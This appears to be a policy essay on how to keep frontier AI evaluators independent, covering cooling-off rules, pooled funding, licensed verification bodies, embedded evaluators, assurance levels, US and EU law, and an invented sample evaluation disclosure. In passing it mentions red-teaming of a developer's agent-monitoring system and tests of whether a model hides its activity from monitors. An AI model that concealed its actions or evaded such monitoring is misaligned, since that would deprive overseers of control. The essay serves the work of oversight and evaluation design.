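A cooling-off period keeps people from evaluating a company they have just left, or from joining a company they have just evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends both. Developers have their own reason to want limits on where evaluators work next, because an evaluator who has seen their research might take a job with a rival. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect trade secrets.

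The difficulty is that people move between developers and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff, ten of whom each left one of four developers in the past four years. A rule that bars those ten from evaluating any of the four would remove a third of the staff from every evaluation of those developers. A rule that bars them only from evaluating their former employer would remove two or three people from each evaluation, if the ten are spread evenly across the four.

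The narrower rule leaves a gap, because someone who used to work for OpenAI may hope that Anthropic does badly. American heart specialists have a useful compromise for their treatment-guideline panels. Bak-Coleman explains that a panelist with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a rival's former employee help build the tests but not score them or write the conclusions. Anyone who starts discussing a job with the developer should leave the evaluation that day.

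Keeping evaluators from joining the developer afterwards is harder, since a nonprofit can't easily compensate them for a lost salary. A ban of six months or a year would at least prevent job offers during an evaluation.

### Who could assign and pay evaluators

The experiment in Gujarat worked because the law already required plants to be audited, so a regulator could change who chose and paid the auditor. In the United States, nobody has that power over AI developers. The EU comes closer because its AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

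The AI Assessment Fund, proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, would rely on voluntary contributions. Leading developers would each give about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million per company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators and rotate them so that no group worked with the same developer for too long.

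Five such companies would raise $50 million to $250 million, making the fund many times larger than the existing AI Safety Fund. But developers could stop contributing after an unfavorable report. A developer could also pay its share and still refuse to give the fund's chosen evaluator a model to test. The Health Effects Institute can survive on partly voluntary support because researchers can measure air pollution without a carmaker's permission. A fund for AI evaluation would need members to promise access to their models as well as money.

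Kalkar and colleagues would make both compulsory. Their proposal concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. It would work in five steps:

1. A designation body decides which organisations qualify, and for which kinds of evaluation.
2. Companies pay fees into a fund, in advance and by law, on a scale that reflects the work involved.
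3. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting plans. A committee chooses among them, and compares prices only after it has excluded weak bids. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick the evaluator.
4. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence.
5. The designation body re-examines some evaluations, including a random selection. A reserve pays for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

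This arrangement has counterparts to most of the safeguards that Duflo and colleagues tested. A committee replaces random assignment, and the prospect of future work replaces pay for accuracy. Repeat checks may work better for AI than for most research, because another team can rerun an AI test within days if the developer keeps the tested version available.

The paper's main precedent is American accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress required public companies to fund a board that oversees their auditors. The paper's main warning comes from credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose and pay these agencies, so a bank that did not get the top rating from one could go to another.

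The proposal's four authors acknowledge that most of the bodies it describes do not exist yet. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how much evaluation governments require. If only two or three groups can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, the committee will also have few evaluators to choose from, and each group will work with the same developers repeatedly, whoever assigns the work.

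### Embedded assessments and assurance levels

Developers have so far chosen to embed evaluators in their companies instead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. These evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with much the same access as its staff. METR had tried the idea in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

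*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would receive any information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator would try to verify or disprove. It warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

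Anthropic's arrangements vary in how well they meet the open letter's conditions. The October agreement with METR fits them fairly well, while Accenture's other business with Anthropic breaks one. Those conditions also include funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. METR's donors provide that, but a fee from Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic has promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues reasonably call vague.

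Embedding mostly improves access to data. The developer still chooses the evaluator and can decline to renew the arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will normalize evaluation on developers' terms. Daily contact may also make evaluators more reluctant to embarrass people they know. These are good reasons to place several evaluators in each company, as the open letter asks, and to let them publish their disagreements.

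*Frontier AI Auditing* offers a way to tell readers how deep an evaluation went. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
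| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label like this would stop a developer from presenting a week of outside testing as a full audit. But the levels mainly describe how far the auditor has to trust the developer, and give readers little help in deciding how far to trust the auditor. An embedded evaluator could reach AAL-2 while hoping for a job at the developer. The paper addresses that problem separately through disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

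### What the law requires

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", though only in certain circumstances. The code expects them to give evaluators appropriate access, but leaves open what that means in practice. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, and presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

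American law is patchier. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed it as of October 2026:

| State law | What it does | What it leaves to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large developers to have an annual audit from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them | They hire the auditor themselves |
| California SB 813 | Creates an official designation for IVOs, which must show independence and expertise | They need not use one |
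| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | Whether to hire one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs | Taking part is voluntary, but verification can help a company's defence in civil cases |

The phrase "financially independent" in the Illinois law probably refers to ties other than the audit fee, such as shares, since the developer retains the auditor and presumably pays it. If so, it would not address an auditor's hope of being hired again next year. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would go further and require assessments every six months by federally licensed IVOs.

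For now, American developers are mostly bound by their own promises. NPR reported that the heads of six companies signed a document at a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document was a sign that no federal regulation would follow for the time being.

### Developers' objections

Outside access creates security risks. Attackers could get into the developer's systems through an evaluator's laptop, and METR has had security incidents of its own. On-site work is a reasonable solution because the developer can control the machines and check what leaves the building. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that the designation body test evaluators' security and revoke the licences of those who mishandle information. These measures favour large evaluators, since a small nonprofit can't afford much of a security team.

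Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work on site, because they may overhear things unrelated to their work. Developers can keep them away from unrelated projects and supervise them, but a supervisor who sits in on interviews will make staff less candid. The open letter therefore asks for private conversations with relevant employees. A confidentiality agreement is a better safeguard than supervision, as long as it doesn't cover the findings.

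The most serious objection is the one Anthropic raised to defend its November redactions, that publishing certain details could speed up rivals. That is an argument for leaving those details out of the published report, but a second outsider could still read them. A government institute that already handles classified material could read the full report and state publicly whether each redaction was necessary. This would not satisfy everyone, but readers would no longer have to rely on only the developer and one evaluator.

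Delay is a stronger objection to these safeguards than cost. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending is 50 cents per $1,000. But leading developers release a model about every two months, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite. The 20 working days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary would take up nearly half of that time. Evaluators can shorten the delay by preparing their tests in advance and starting on earlier versions of the model. If a model is close to a dangerous threshold, though, the developer should accept a later release.

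Developers may also fear that evaluators will discover something embarrassing or illegal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests agreeing in advance how to publish such findings and how to handle legal demands for them. Such an agreement is fair to the developer, but a company can't expect an evaluation to be credible if it will only host one that finds no problems.

### The safeguards sorted

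| Safeguard | Does it carry over? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication right | Yes | A contract, with a right to report unfinished evaluations |
| No outcome-dependent pay | Yes | A contract that also rules out bonuses for finding failures |
| Recusal | Yes | Enough staff to replace the person who steps aside |
| Stage-by-stage disclosure | Yes | A contract that doesn't forbid it |
| Preregistration | With changes | A plan written before the model arrives and kept secret until the tests are over |
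| Independent analysis | With changes | The right to sample and analyse records on the developer's premises |
| Custody of the data | With changes | Test questions that the developer never receives, or at least may not keep |
| Limits on redaction | With changes | An expiry date, and a line for each conclusion on what it rested on |
| Cooling-off periods | With changes | Rules tied to the former employer and to the person's role |
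| Repeat checks | With changes | A promise to keep the tested version of the model available |
| Central payment | Only in a weak form | A law, or developers who keep paying after a bad report |
| Random or outside assignment | Not yet in the United States | A body that can make a developer accept an evaluator |

### A disclosure for an AI evaluation

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks it covers and the contexts to which its results apply. A full disclosure can start with these points and then go through the stages of the study. In the following invented example, a developer called Harrow has asked a nonprofit called Tidewater to test H-4, Harrow's unreleased model.

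| Stage | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "We tested whether H-4 can break into a simulated company network without human help. We used a version without safeguards, so the results do not show how often the public version would refuse." |
| Choice of question | "Harrow proposed the subject. We added a test of whether the model hides its activity. Harrow declined our request to test the agents it uses internally." |
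| Choice of evaluator | "Harrow approached us. We had tested two of its earlier models. One colleague left Harrow 14 months ago and took no part. Another began job talks with Harrow on the third day and left the evaluation that day." |
| Payment | "Harrow paid us $180,000 on fixed dates, about 6% of our annual income, and gave us free use of its models worth about $40,000. None of our staff or major donors has told us of any shares in Harrow or its direct competitors." |
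| Design | "We wrote the plan before we received the model and published its hash on 2 March. The full plan is in the appendix. We ran 38 of the 40 planned tasks and dropped two for lack of time." |
| Access to materials and data | "We asked for 20 working days and received nine. We could read the model's written reasoning. The tasks ran on Harrow's servers, and Harrow agreed not to store them. We also drew 300 internal records at random from those its monitoring had not flagged." |
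| Analysis | "We scored every task. Harrow's engineers fixed two faults in our setup and did not see the scores until we had finished. Another evaluator repeated eight tasks and reached the same result on seven." |
| Writing | "We wrote the report. Harrow had ten days to comment. We corrected a figure for computing costs and declined to add a comparison with a weaker rival model." |
| Publication | "Harrow could not block this report, and we could have disclosed its withdrawal. It removed two passages on security grounds. We have marked both and will restore them in 12 months." |
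| What the conclusions rest on | "H-4 completed 11 of the 38 tasks, and the evidence for this is all in the report. We also think that Harrow's monitoring would catch most such attacks, but that rests mainly on a passage Harrow removed. From the published evidence alone, we would call the question open." |
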